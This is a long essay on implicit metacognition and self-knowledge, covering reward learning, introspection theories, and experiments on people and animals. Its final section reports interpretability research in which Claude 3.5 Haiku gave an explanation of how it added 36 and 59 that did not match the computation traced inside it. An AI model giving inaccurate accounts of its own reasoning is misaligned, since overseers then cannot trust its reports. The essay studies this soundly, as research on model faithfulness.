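The same distinctions apply to the building sticks task, in which people start with a short or a long stick. During a problem, a participant should be able to say which stick she is considering and whether it looks too long. Just afterward, she can probably remember which one she tried first, though students who had to remember letters while solving the problems often said they had forgotten how they started.

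She may also be able to say which way of starting has worked more often lately by thinking back over the last few problems. Schunn, Lovett and Reder asked whether the success rates had changed, which is harder to answer because it also depends on much earlier problems.

If asked about her usual strategy, she may describe what people generally do in such a task, as Reder's participants may have done in the story experiment. Asking how much past success influenced her, compared with the appearance of the sticks, is like asking for decision weights. Morris and colleagues' results give some reason to expect an accurate answer, but their participants could see every feature in a table, and their analysis assumed that each person's weights stayed the same throughout. In the building sticks task, past success does not appear on the screen, and its influence is expected to change.

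"Why did you start with the short stick?" is the riskiest question. If she thought "short ones have been working" before she picked it up, she can say so, but if a small change in the strength of a habit determined her choice, she has no such thought to remember. In that case, she will probably say that the short stick looked closer to the right length, which is plausible and may be partly true.

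Comparing participants with observers could help show which of these answers depend on privileged access. One group of observers would read only a description of the task, and another would watch a participant's moves and see which ones worked. If the first group answered as accurately as the participants, general theories would be enough to explain the participants' reports. If only the second group did, the participants could have learned about themselves by watching what they did. Participants would have to answer more accurately than both groups to provide evidence of privileged access. The students who correctly reported that the success rates had changed may have noticed only what an observer would have.

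## Whether monitoring without awareness counts as metacognition

Suppose a woman is judging whether multiplication equations are true, and more and more of the false answers have the wrong parity. She checks parity more often as the check settles more of the equations, but she has no idea that she is doing so. If her choices depend on some record of how well the check has worked, is this metacognition?

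Part of the disagreement is only about the word "metacognition", and Spehn and Reder "wish to remain agnostic" about whether it implies awareness. Calling the woman's record metacognitive rather than merely implicit doesn't change any prediction about what she will do. Those predictions depend on whether the record gives her a feeling before she acts, and on whether it is about her own thinking or only about which responses earn a reward.

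### Does monitoring have to produce a feeling?

The woman might reason that she can rely on the parity rule because she learned it at school, or she might just feel that a glance at the last digit will be enough. Koriat argues that being conscious of this feeling gives her some choice, even though she is unaware of what causes it. For example, if the experimenter warns her that none of the remaining answers will break the parity rule, she can multiply even though checking the last digit still feels promising. Without the feeling, the same processes would influence her behaviour automatically.

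In a 1996 study, Koriat and Morris Goldsmith asked students to answer general-knowledge questions and rate their confidence, then let them choose which answers to volunteer, with a reward for accuracy. The correlation between confidence and volunteering was .97 when students had to recall the answers. In another experiment, people relied heavily on their confidence even when it barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. These results show that people act in line with the confidence they report, but not that the feeling of confidence causes their choices, because an unconscious signal that produced both would give the same correlation.

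Spehn and Reder use this gap to challenge the argument that if metacognitive judgements influence behaviour and are central to consciousness, then consciousness seems to influence behaviour too. They reply that monitoring and control may work without consciousness, so consciousness could still be *epiphenomenal*, meaning that it accompanies mental processes but has no effects of its own. This is a fair objection to the argument, but it gives no reason to think that consciousness does nothing, since a conscious hunch may guide someone else even if the woman's record guides her without a conscious step.

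In their reply, *Conscious and Unconscious Metacognition*, Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2000) concede that a person's strategy can change automatically, and they leave unconscious monitoring as an open question. They prefer not to call such monitoring an unconscious *feeling* of knowing, because they think feelings are conscious by nature. This objection is about terminology, and Spehn and Reder could accept it without changing the substance of their view.

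Koriat and Levy-Sadot also question whether any unconscious judgement takes place. In a 1996 experiment by John Bargh and two colleagues, students who had seen words associated with old age walked more slowly down a corridor. Later attempts to reproduce this result have failed. Koriat and Levy-Sadot point out that even if the words had this effect, we could explain it without supposing that the students had formed a new unconscious belief. Perhaps seeing 17 and 13 many times likewise makes people try to remember an answer without any unconscious judgement that they know it.

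This comparison works better for familiarity than for success rates. Merely seeing something can prime it, but learning from success requires registering whether an attempt worked. If the woman checks parity more often because the check has succeeded, and not just because she has seen many answers with the wrong parity, priming is not enough to explain her behaviour, though ordinary reward learning might be.

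Comstock (2019), in *What Do We Need to Know to Know that Animals are Conscious*, argues that metacognition is conscious by definition. He asks how anyone could think about their own thinking without being conscious of who is doing it, and notes that people do not do so under general anaesthesia. But people cannot judge equations under anaesthesia either, and it doesn't follow that they are aware of every process involved in judging them. Comstock would call "implicit metacognition" simply cognition, and he suspects that the label is a semantic matter. His definition is useful to him for finding out which animals are conscious of what they know. However, no experiment on the woman could refute it, and it doesn't help explain her record.

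The definition is also less obvious than it seems to Comstock. Dienes and Perner, in *The metacognitive implications of the implicit-explicit distinction*, adopt a theory in which a mental state becomes conscious when the person has a suitable thought about being in it. Someone consciously sees the word "butter" if she thinks, without noticing any inference, that she sees it. That thought is usually unconscious, since making it conscious would take another thought about it. If this theory is right, thinking about one's own mental states is mostly unconscious.

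The philosopher Joëlle Proust defends a kind of metacognition in which a person or animal monitors and controls its own cognitive activity without needing concepts of mental states or representing that activity as mental. Proust calls this *procedural metacognition* in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition* (2019). Some of the evidence comes from an experiment in which three-and-a-half-year-olds learned which objects went with which animals, and later chose answers and rated their confidence on a row of smiley faces. Their ratings did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but they looked longer at the confident faces when they were right.

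The woman's record isn't procedural metacognition if she feels nothing. Critics object that if predicting and correcting one's own activity were enough for metacognition, the systems that control movement would count as metacognitive too. Proust replies that automatic systems drive behaviour blindly, whereas metacognition produces conscious feelings that the individual can use or ignore. Koriat and Proust agree on this point. Procedural metacognition therefore supports Spehn and Reder less than its name suggests, because only the processes that produce the feeling are unconscious.

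### Is the record about her thinking?

Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, raise a different objection. They argue that a metacognitive process must be *about* another mental process, not merely control it. Attention controls perception but is not generally considered metacognitive. It also involves a kind of monitoring, since part of the system checks whether things a person is ignoring have become relevant, but this monitoring assesses the things themselves rather than the person's perceptions of them.

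Carruthers and Williams discuss experiments in which a monkey judges, for example, whether a pattern of dots is dense or sparse. The monkey gets food for a right answer and a dull wait for a wrong one, but it can also skip to the next trial. Macaques skip more often when the judgement is harder, and some researchers have inferred that the monkeys know they are uncertain. Carruthers and Williams think the monkeys only need to expect a bad outcome in order to skip.

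Suppose the food is worth 1, the wait after a wrong answer is worth −0.5 and skipping is worth 0. With two possible answers, a guess is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so guessing is better than skipping. With six, a guess is worth about 0.17 × 1 − 0.83 × 0.5 = −0.25, so skipping is better. Capuchin monkeys behaved in roughly this way: they made no sensible use of the skip option when there were two answers, but began to when there were six.

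This explanation requires an estimate of the chance of being right. The monkey may base that estimate on having learned that medium-density patterns often lead to a wait, which is knowledge about patterns. But if the estimate depends on how unsteady its own perception is, the monkey is using information about its own mind, whether or not it has any concept of a mind.

Proust cites an experiment on rats that seems to favour the latter. The rats identified the main smell in a mixture and then had to wait several seconds for a reward, but could give up and start again. Even when the mixture was the same, they were not equally willing to wait after right and wrong choices, so they had not simply learned which mixtures lead to a reward. But the same mixture can smell slightly different from one trial to the next. A rat that gave up might have been responding to a mixture that smelled nearly balanced,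 which Carruthers and Williams could still describe as uncertainty about the world.

The woman's case is different because she has learned to favour a way of thinking. Her record concerns checking parity, whereas a monkey's might concern a button. Carruthers and Williams could answer that a number can be attached to a procedure without being about it, much as a thicker rope makes one bucket better to use without describing the bucket.

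Dienes and Perner distinguish degrees of explicitness in what a person represents. At the lowest degree, she explicitly represents only a property, such as "works well". At a higher degree, she represents a complete fact and when it held, such as "The parity check has worked on most of the recent equations." She is consciously aware of the fact only at the highest degree, where she also represents that she *knows* it.

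ACT-R, a software model of the mind, gives each rule a utility, which is a number for the rule's value. A utility would fit the lowest degree. It changes with success, but nothing in the number identifies the parity check, and it concerns that check only because of where the model stores it. By Dienes and Perner's definition, the utility can therefore represent the woman's method implicitly, even if it makes explicit only how good something is.

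Dienes and Perner also distinguish two ways of controlling an action. In *vehicle control*, the most strongly activated action occurs, with no representation that it should. In *content control*, the person represents what she is supposed to do, such as "multiply first, whatever the last digit is". In their classification, the implicit control that Reder describes is vehicle control.

This classification can be tested, because it implies that people should find it hard to hold back knowledge that they do not represent as knowledge. In experiments on sequence learning, people who had practised pressing buttons in an order governed by hidden rules kept following the rules after the experimenter told them not to. A researcher could likewise tell people doing the woman's task to multiply every time. If those who had seen many parity violations still showed a larger parity effect than those who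 had seen few, the record would be influencing them in a way they could not stop.

Shea, Boldt and colleagues (2014), in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, use a less demanding definition of metacognition than Carruthers and Williams seem to. They require a representation of some property of a cognitive process, such as its reliability. Suppose the average firing rate of a group of neurons represents the length of a line. The variation in firing rate across the group carries information about how reliable that estimate is. If the brain uses this information to weight the estimate, Shea and colleagues count it as metacognition, whether or not the person is aware of it.

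The woman's record might still fail Shea and colleagues' test. They hold that a representation of value can guide control without being metacognitive, so it matters whether her record represents how reliable the check is or how much reward it brings. The older version of ACT-R kept a separate estimate of each rule's chance of success, which looks like a measure of reliability. The later version combines success and speed into a single value. The two versions can make very similar choices, but only the older one clearly contains the kind of representation the test requires.

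Nicholas Shea has also argued that the signals that correct such values are about other representations. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* explains that, on his view, the signal indicates that a stored estimate of reward is inaccurate. If the parity check has a utility of 16 and then earns nothing, the error is −16, which indicates that 16 was too high. But if this is enough for metacognition, almost any animal that learns from rewards this way has it, and we learn very little about the woman by calling her metacognitive.

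Shea and colleagues accept that implicit metacognition could rest on simple reward learning, so the two are not always competing explanations. It is more useful to ask whether the woman has learned to value a response, a method, or her own reliability in using that method.

### A test with addition

We cannot tell from the parity effect alone whether monitoring without awareness counts as metacognition. Proust lists rules by the psychologist Robert Hampton for identifying metacognition in animals. One is that learned associations with cues in the environment must not explain the behaviour. An odd answer is such a cue, since the woman could learn to reject odd answers on sight without monitoring any method.

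A better test would be to move her to a task that calls for the same method but a different response to odd answers. Addition would do. A sum is even if both numbers are even or both are odd, so odd totals are as common as even ones. After practising on multiplication, she would judge sums without being told whether she was right. The researcher would compare her with people whose multiplication list had contained few parity violations:

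| False sum | If she learned to reject odd answers | If she learned to check parity |
|---|---|---|
| 36 + 48 = 85 | Faster | Faster |
| 37 + 48 = 84 | No faster | Faster |
| 37 + 48 = 87 | Faster | No faster, perhaps slower |

The last two sums distinguish between the explanations. In 37 + 48 = 84, the answer is even but should be odd, so only people who check parity have an advantage. Checking parity doesn't help with 37 + 48 = 87, because the answer is odd, as it should be. The researcher could also have people answer aloud instead of pressing a key, in case they had learned something about the key.

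If the parity check carried over to addition, this would be good evidence that the record concerned a general method. A failure to carry over would be harder to interpret, because people may keep a separate record of how well a method works for each type of problem, and some may not think of the parity rule for sums, which is slightly different.

Even a clear transfer would be compatible with reward learning, since a person can learn that a mental procedure leads to reward just as she can learn that a button does. To show that she monitors her own performance, a researcher would have to change how well she carries out the check without changing what she earns. For example, she could receive a fixed payment and no feedback while doing a second task that made her misjudge parity more often. If she went back to multiplying, she would be responding to something about her own performance, because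 no reward had changed. The checks would also have to take as long as before, because a slower check is worse in itself and the delay would lower ACT-R's utilities.

### Do implicit and explicit judgements share a signal?

Carruthers and Williams describe a study in which Nicholson, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave autistic and non-autistic adults two similar tasks. In one, modelled on tasks for monkeys, participants could skip difficult judgements. In the other, they stated their confidence in their judgements. If both tasks draw on the same metacognitive signal, people who skip at the right moments should also state their confidence accurately. The correlation between the two abilities was nearly zero in both groups. The autistic group did worse than the non-autistic group only on the confidence task. People who were better at understanding other people's minds also did better on the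 confidence task, but not on the skipping task.

Carruthers and Williams conclude that the skipping task is not really metacognitive. That conclusion depends on how consistently the task measures differences between people, because two tests will not correlate if one of them yields mostly noise. The confidence task must have measured something, since it was related to understanding other minds, but there is no similar evidence for the skipping task.

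If the result holds up, it is a greater problem for Koriat and Proust than for Spehn and Reder. If people used a conscious feeling to decide when to skip, they should also have been able to use it when they stated their confidence. Spehn and Reder would have no reason to expect a correlation, because an unconscious signal that fed directly into control would not have been available for those confidence reports. Carruthers and Williams acknowledge that implicit and explicit metacognition might be separate abilities, but see little reason to believe it.

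Shea and colleagues propose a reason for having both systems. Within one person, a fast, implicit system can use signs of reliability without needing to express them. Two people working together can't use the signs in each other's heads, so they need a slower, explicit system that puts some of those signs into a form they can communicate. If the woman can say "I'm fairly sure about the odd ones", a partner can decide how much to trust her, but until she can say it, her record can improve only her own choices.

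Two-system accounts predict that a demanding second task should impair the explicit system much more than the implicit one. In the building sticks experiments, the letter task seemed to reduce noticing more than unreported adaptation, which is weak evidence for this pattern. The pattern would also fit a theory in which the implicit system is only reward learning.

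## Whether self-knowledge requires conscious access

Suppose starting with the short stick has worked on 80% of a student's problems in the building sticks task. Her mind registers this reliably, and she now usually starts short when the sticks look evenly matched. But when the experimenter asks which way of starting works better, she sincerely answers that neither does. Does she know that starting short works 80% of the time? If so, is that self-knowledge?

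Some psychologists define knowledge broadly enough to include information that a person can't put into words. *Unconscious knowledge*, for example, defines it as information about the environment that an organism with a nervous system can acquire, store and retrieve. But bodies also use a great deal of information that nobody would say the person knows. Dienes and Perner mention detectors in the liver that signal the presence of glucose, which can work perfectly in someone who has no idea what her blood sugar is.

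### Whose information it is, and what it is about

Philosophers call a state *personal* if it belongs to the person as a whole and *subpersonal* if it belongs only to some mechanism inside her. If she can use information for many purposes, that is a good sign that it is personal. If the student's record only makes her more likely to pick up the short stick, as a utility would in the ACT-R model, it looks subpersonal. But if she would also bet on starting short and advise a friend to do it, the record would have most of the effects of a belief, and her failure to put it into words would be a weak reason to deny that she knows it.

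Even then, her knowledge would be about the sticks. She could have learned from watching somebody else that starting short works on 80% of these problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) explains that self-knowledge usually means knowledge of one's own mental states, such as what one feels, believes or wants. The student would have self-knowledge if she knew that she *expects* starting short to work. She could have this expectation without knowing it, just as a dog can expect its dinner without thinking about expectations.

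A parity check is a mental procedure, so a record of how often it works is a little closer to self-knowledge. Keeping such a record still isn't what philosophers usually mean by introspection, which reveals current or very recent mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) adds that parts of the brain may constantly monitor other parts without any special reflection by the person, but that philosophers generally don't mean this by introspection either.

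### Knowledge that a person can reason with

One argument for requiring conscious access is that people need it to assess their own beliefs. Tyler Burge holds that rational people have a duty to keep their beliefs consistent and in line with the evidence, which requires them to rely on judgements about what they believe. The University of Notre Dame's *A guide to Shoemaker’s ‘Self-knowledge and inner sense’* (2004) sets out a related point from Sydney Shoemaker. When new evidence is hard to interpret, a person has to work out which arguments bear on her beliefs, and this depends on what she already believes. She cannot criticise a belief in this way if she has no access to it. Anyone who thinks that knowledge must be open to such criticism will conclude that the student's record is not knowledge.

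Suppose the experimenter tells the student that starting long will work on 80% of problems from now on. If she consciously believed that starting short works better, she could drop the belief at once. A record like ACT-R's would change only as new results came in. In the run worked through earlier, the model needed seven results before it favoured starting long. In the meantime, the student could override the record by deliberately starting long, but her decision wouldn't correct it.

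The weak point is the assumption that knowledge must be open to conscious criticism. People revise most of their beliefs without reviewing them. Someone who hears rain on the roof stops believing that it is dry outside, usually without thinking about the old belief. Her belief would respond equally well to a friend's remark or a weather forecast, whereas the student's record responds only to the results of her own attempts. The record's isolation from everything else she learns, rather than its being closed to conscious criticism, is a good reason to doubt that it is her knowledge, and information could be isolated to a greater or lesser degree.

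### Could a rational person be blind to her own beliefs?

Shoemaker's best-known argument is that no rational person could be *self-blind*, meaning unable to introspect at all. A self-blind person would be intelligent and would understand what beliefs are, but she could discover her own only as other people do, for example by observing her behaviour. Shoemaker reasons that if people learned about their own minds through an inner sense, someone could lack that sense just as a blind person lacks sight.

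Byrne and Paul (2015), in *Shoemaker on self-blindness*, lay out the argument using his example of a self-blind man named George:

1. George is rational, so he sees that it would be absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe it is", and he avoids saying such things.
2. He also sees that he should give the same answer to "Do you believe it is raining?" as to "Is it raining?"
3. By reasoning in this way, he can behave exactly like someone with ordinary self-knowledge.
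4. If George could do this and still be self-blind, everyone else might be self-blind too.
5. That is absurd, so self-blindness is impossible.

Byrne and Paul doubt that George could always act like someone who isn't self-blind. Suppose his cat has come in soaking wet and the forecast is for rain, but he is walking out without an umbrella, carrying papers that rain would ruin. His evidence suggests both that it is raining and that he doesn't believe it. Shoemaker replies that George should also take into account that he has evidence of rain. But George has that evidence only if he believes that the cat came in wet, and a self-blind man cannot assume he knows what he believes.

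The argument depends most on the step from George's behaviour to his knowledge. As Byrne and Paul point out, Shoemaker may only have described a way to fake self-knowledge. Even if George does have self-knowledge, other people may have an inner sense and use George's reasoning as a backup. Similarly, people with red-green colour blindness use other cues so successfully that they usually don't realise they are colour-blind until someone tests them.

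Other critics accept that self-blindness may be impossible but deny that this refutes the idea of an inner sense. In *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore's Paradox*, Kind (2003) argues that Shoemaker conflates introspective awareness with self-knowledge. Parrott (2017), in *Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge*, argues that a mental state and a person's belief about it can still be entirely distinct, which makes it easier to explain why people are sometimes ignorant or wrong about their own minds.

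Shoemaker's argument does not settle the student's case, whichever side is right. George can say whether he believes it is raining because he can say whether it is raining. The student cannot use his method, because her record does not help her tell whether starting short works better. Shoemaker also allows for particular failures of self-knowledge, such as that of a wounded soldier who notices his pain only after the battle. He rules out a rational person who has no introspective access to a whole class of her mental states.

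Shoemaker's own theory is that the same core brain state can underlie both a belief and the belief that one has it, with the second depending on a wider set of connections to the rest of the mind. If so, people do not need to observe their beliefs inwardly to know what they are. The student may be missing these wider connections, and ACT-R's utilities lack connections of this kind.

### Knowing one's mind by making it up

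Moran (2004), in *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, distinguishes two kinds of question people ask about their own minds. A person answers a *theoretical* question, such as "What is it that I feel about him?", by discovering a state she is already in. She answers a *deliberative* question, such as what she thinks of her chances of arriving on time, by reaching a conclusion. In this example, she thinks about the traffic and the distance, not about herself.

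Moran uses the term *transparency* for the way a person can answer a question about her own belief by considering a question about the world. By weighing the reasons, she makes up her mind and so settles what she believes. She can then state her belief without evidence about herself. This works only if her conclusion does determine what she believes.

When the student is asked whether she thinks starting short works better, she looks at the sticks, finds no reason to favour either start and concludes that neither is better. Her conclusion may be sincere, but if she keeps starting short, it has not changed whatever guides her choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of transparency raise a similar problem, that considering a question may create a new belief instead of revealing an old one. Defenders can fairly reply that the person still knows her new belief,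 but this does not help a researcher who wants to know what guided the last 30 choices.

Moran treats transparency as a demand on rational people, not a logical guarantee, and accepts that they sometimes have to rely on evidence about themselves. The student could look through a list of her moves and infer that she favours starting short. She would then know something true about herself, but only as she might know it about a stranger, and she would still see no reason for the preference. Moran's argument therefore supports requiring conscious access for one important kind of self-knowledge, the kind that lets a person endorse her beliefs, but not for every kind.

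### Whether consciousness justifies self-knowledge

Declan Smithies connects self-knowledge to consciousness through justification. His argument in *A Simple Theory of Introspection* runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that one of your mental states justifies a belief, but you are in no position to know that you are in that state.
2. You could then be justified in holding the belief while doubting or denying that you have any justification for it.
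3. Nobody can ever be justified in doing that.
4. So you are always in a position to know the mental states that determine what you are justified in believing.

Smithies holds that conscious experiences are the basic states of this kind. He thinks an evil demon could deceive a perfectly rational person about the world outside her, but that rationality requires her to know the states that justify her beliefs. In *Belief and Self‐Knowledge*, Smithies (2016) extends this account from experiences to beliefs, defining a belief as a disposition to judge that something is true when one consciously considers it. On this definition, the student does not believe that starting short works better, because she considers the question and judges that it doesn't, so her record is not a counterexample to his theory.

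The third step is the most open to question. Suppose a pilot correctly calculates that she has enough fuel, then hears that a lack of oxygen may be affecting her reasoning. Her figures still support her conclusion, but she now has good reason to doubt that they do. Smithies regards self-knowledge as an ideal of rationality, so he can reply that an ideally rational pilot would recognise the quality of her own reasoning. But the argument implies less about what real people know the more it relies on this ideal.

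Smithies's thesis that rational thinkers know all their beliefs also depends heavily on how he defines belief. Gertler (2022), in *Smithies on Self-Knowledge of Beliefs*, calls the thesis "striking", but it is less striking if a state that a person would not endorse on reflection doesn't count as a belief. Someone who defines beliefs by what people do will think that Smithies's definition excludes the very cases in which people might fail to know what they believe.

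### Reliable self-scanning

David Armstrong thought introspection works much like ordinary perception. When someone sees a tree, a causal process gives her a true belief about it, and she does not have to understand how her eyes work. Armstrong proposed that a "self-scanning process" in the brain likewise detects mental states and produces beliefs about them. If a reliable process is enough for knowledge of the tree, it should also be enough for knowledge of one's own mind, even if the person never notices the scanning.

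Critics object that reliability is not enough for self-knowledge, and some argue that the person must also have access to the relevant reasons. This disagreement is about knowledge in general, and the student's case cannot resolve it because she lacks self-knowledge even by Armstrong's standard. The results of her attempts update her record, which changes what she does next, but self-knowledge would also require a process that detects her expectation and produces the belief that she has that expectation.

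Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich describe a simple mechanism that could give people knowledge of their own beliefs. It copies a belief, adds "I believe that" to the front and stores the result with the person's other beliefs. The copying could be entirely unconscious, but the result would be an ordinary belief that the person could normally report. Alvin Goldman objects that Nichols and Stich do not explain how the mechanism distinguishes a belief from a desire, or a strong belief from a weak one. Strength matters because expecting a method to work 80% of the time is different from expecting it to work 55%.

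### The unconscious thoughts behind conscious states

Dienes and Perner adopt the philosopher David Rosenthal's theory of consciousness, in which a state is conscious if the person thinks, without noticing any inference, that she is in it. That thought is conscious only if she has another thought about it. Nobody has an endless series of such thoughts, so the last one is always unconscious. Every conscious state therefore depends on an unconscious thought about one's own mind. If these thoughts count as knowledge, unconscious self-knowledge is very common.

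Matthew Boyle holds that a person's awareness of a conscious belief is part of the belief. He therefore rejects the premise that being conscious of a state takes a separate thought about it, which could itself be unconscious. This is the best reply to Rosenthal, although Boyle then has to explain how a belief about the weather can include awareness of oneself.

Even if Rosenthal's theory is correct, it does not give the student unconscious knowledge of her expectation. If she had the right kind of thought about the expectation, the expectation would be conscious, and she could presumably report it. The theory allows a person to have unconscious knowledge of a conscious state. Through inference, a person can also have conscious knowledge of an unconscious state. Dienes and Perner imagine a participant who reports seeing nothing but reasons that she must have seen the word "butter", because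 it came to mind so easily. She has worked out that she saw the word, but this does not make her seeing conscious.

### The regress argument

A more general argument is that monitoring cannot always need further monitoring:

1. Suppose that monitoring gives a person knowledge only if she consciously monitors it.
2. The conscious monitoring would itself give her knowledge only if she consciously monitored that too, and so on without end.
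3. Nobody can monitor her own mind at infinitely many levels.
4. So if people gain any knowledge by monitoring, some of it comes from monitoring that they do not consciously monitor.

People can handle only a few levels of thoughts about thoughts. *Metacognitive and Non-Metacognitive Processes in Arithmetic Performance* explains that there could in theory be any number of levels, but that people usually use only two or three. It gives the example of a sentence from James Joyce's *Ulysses* about what Bloom thought Stephen thought about Bloom's thoughts about Stephen, which readers may have to work out step by step.

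The argument is valid, but hardly anyone needs to accept its first premise. A philosopher can require that the result of monitoring be conscious without requiring the person to monitor how she got it. Requiring the student to be able to tell which start works better produces no regress. The regress argument therefore shows that unconscious processes can contribute to self-knowledge, but it leaves open whether their results must be conscious.

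### Interpreting oneself without noticing

Peter Carruthers agrees that the processes behind self-knowledge are unconscious, but he denies that they scan beliefs directly. He proposes that people have a single faculty for understanding minds, which evolved for understanding others and was later used on themselves. It combines sensory information, including inner speech, with what they know about the situation. Beliefs and decisions are not sensory, so on this account people can know their own only by interpretation.

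The philosopher Krista Lawlor gives an example of how this might work. A woman standing by her son's crib finds the words "have another" going through her mind. They could express a real wish for a second child or just an idle thought. She imagines holding a newborn, notices that this makes her happy and concludes that she does want another child.

Lawlor's example involves deliberate thought, but Carruthers thinks people usually interpret themselves without realising it. Alison Gopnik similarly suggests that self-knowledge seems direct because people have so much practice at interpreting minds that they overlook the interpretation. In the same way, a chess expert may feel that she simply sees that a move is strong, although her judgement depends on years of learning.

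The crucial premise is that the faculty has no direct access to beliefs. Nichols and Stich argue against it on the grounds that autistic people often struggle with tasks about other people's beliefs but can describe their own mental states in autobiographies. This suggests that understanding others and knowing oneself are separate abilities. Nicholson and colleagues, however, found a link between understanding other minds and judging one's own confidence, which suggests that one ability serves both purposes. Neither finding is decisive, because an autobiographer has years to work out what she felt, and two separate abilities can still be correlated.

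Moran would object that someone who has to interpret her own beliefs is estranged from them. Carruthers can reply that interpretation feels like estrangement only when it is slow enough to notice. A more serious problem for his theory is that it can explain almost any pattern of accuracy. For example, people who chose between homes described their own priorities more accurately than observers who had seen the same choices. They may have had direct access to those priorities, but they also had silent speech, images and feelings to interpret, which the observers lacked.

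### When a sincere report contradicts behaviour

The student says that neither start works better but keeps starting short. Each theory suggests a different reading of her report and her choices:

| Theory | Her report | Her choices |
|---|---|---|
| Moran | States the conclusion she has reached | Show a tendency that she has not endorsed |
| Smithies | Is probably true of what she believes | Do not show a belief, because she rejects it on reflection |
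| Shoemaker | Is normally reliable about what a rational person believes | Show either a rare failure of self-knowledge or something other than an ordinary belief |
| Armstrong | May be wrong because the scan missed her expectation | May be better evidence of what she expects |
| Rosenthal | Covers only her conscious thoughts | May show an unconscious expectation |
| Carruthers | Interprets whatever evidence she noticed | Give her, or an observer, evidence for a better interpretation |

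None of these theories counts the record as self-knowledge merely because it guides her choices. Armstrong, Rosenthal and Carruthers allow unconscious processes to produce self-knowledge, but each requires her to have a belief or thought about her own mind.

Whether her report is false depends on exactly what she says. "Neither start works better" is a claim about the sticks, and it is false. "I think neither start works better" is a claim about her opinion, so it may be true. "I don't favour either" is false if it describes her choices, but may be true if it describes her intentions. A researcher who treats all three as the same denial could mistake an error about the sticks for a failure of introspection.

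Behaviour can show that a person's report about their own mind is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman, Kate, who believes her therapist when he tells her that she distrusts her mother. If Kate relies on her mother and confides in her, that behaviour is better evidence of her attitude than her sincere report, which only repeats what the therapist told her.

Behaviour is less decisive when someone reports a decision. Moran discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler, who has to be realistic about his own weakness but is also answerable for what he does. Suppose the gambler resolves to stop and says, "I won't gamble tonight." His past gives everyone, including him, good reason to expect him to gamble. If he does, his prediction was wrong, but he may still have been right that he intended to stop.

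## Whether language models describe their own reasoning correctly

Researchers can examine part of a language model's calculation and compare it with the model's explanation. When they study how a student checked an equation, they have only her response times and her own account.

A language model produces text one *token* (a word, part of a word or a character) at a time. It turns the text so far into lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Some layers process the information at each token, and others, called attention layers, carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The result is a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. If a user asks how the model got an answer, the same process produces the explanation. Attention layers could carry information about the earlier calculation into the explanation,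 but nothing requires them to. Human writing contains many explanations of arithmetic, and a model can produce a plausible one from the patterns in that writing alone.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. It answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, then adding 3, 5 and 1 to make 9.

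The Anthropic researchers found a different method inside the model. One pathway estimated the size of the sum, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to reach "near 92". Another worked out the last digit from the 6 and the 9, without using the tens digits. The two results then combined to give 95. The estimate can be rough because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so any estimate between 90 and 100 leads to 95.

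*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper, describes the method the researchers used to find these pathways. A single artificial neuron often has several unrelated functions, which makes it hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate the neurons' output using up to 30 million *features*, only a small fraction of which are active at once. To interpret the arithmetic features, they gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded when each feature was active. One feature, for example, was active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9.

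They then drew a graph of how the active features affected one another on a single problem. A feature's direct effect on another is its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between them, so an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 give an effect of 3. Most graphs are far too large to read, so the researchers removed the parts that contributed little to the answer.

We should expect features for particular pairs of digits because of how features are computed. Each feature adds a score for the first number to a score for the second, and becomes active if the total is high enough. Suppose one feature were active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, because both make 5. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four scores, so at least one of those pairs would also activate the feature, although neither makes 5. The model therefore cannot go from the two numbers to a general "makes 5" feature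 in one step, and needs an intermediate step, such as features for particular pairs.

### Does the model really not carry the one?

The graph describes the imitation, which may work differently from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues therefore tested it by suppressing groups of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which kept the correct tens digit but had the last digit of 9 + 9. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. The experiment supports the claim that the two pathways are separable, but it is less able to explain what happens when one of them fails.

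Neither answer rules out carrying, because 9 + 9 and 6 + 6 also produce a 1 to carry. Suppressing the last-digit features gave better evidence. It left the estimate of "near 92" mostly intact, so the estimate does not seem to depend on a carried 1. A more direct test would replace the features for 6 and 9 with those for 1 and 2, which need no carrying. The answer should then be 93 if the tens digit comes from the estimate, or 83 if it comes from carrying.

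The method also does not explain why attention layers move information from one place to another, and it leaves part of each calculation as unexplained error. Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. The part they could not trace could include a carrying step. But the pathways they found are enough to produce the answer, and experiments on the original model broadly confirm them, so the model's explanation was probably wrong about the tens digit. It was partly right about the last digit, since the model does use the fact that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5.

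### How close the parallel with people is

The model's explanation resembles the ones Nisbett and Wilson's participants gave. Anyone who had learned addition at school could have written it without knowing anything about the model, so it provides no evidence of privileged access. The wording of the question may also have led to this answer, because "How did you get that?" can mean "How does one work that out?", and the school method is a good answer to that question.

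Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but it learns to add through whatever internal changes make its answers more accurate, so its explanation need not match its method. This convincingly explains how a mismatch could arise, but the researchers traced how the model produced the answer, 95, and not how it produced the explanation. To confirm their account, they would have to trace a word in the explanation, such as "carried", and see whether it depends on the features that computed the sum.

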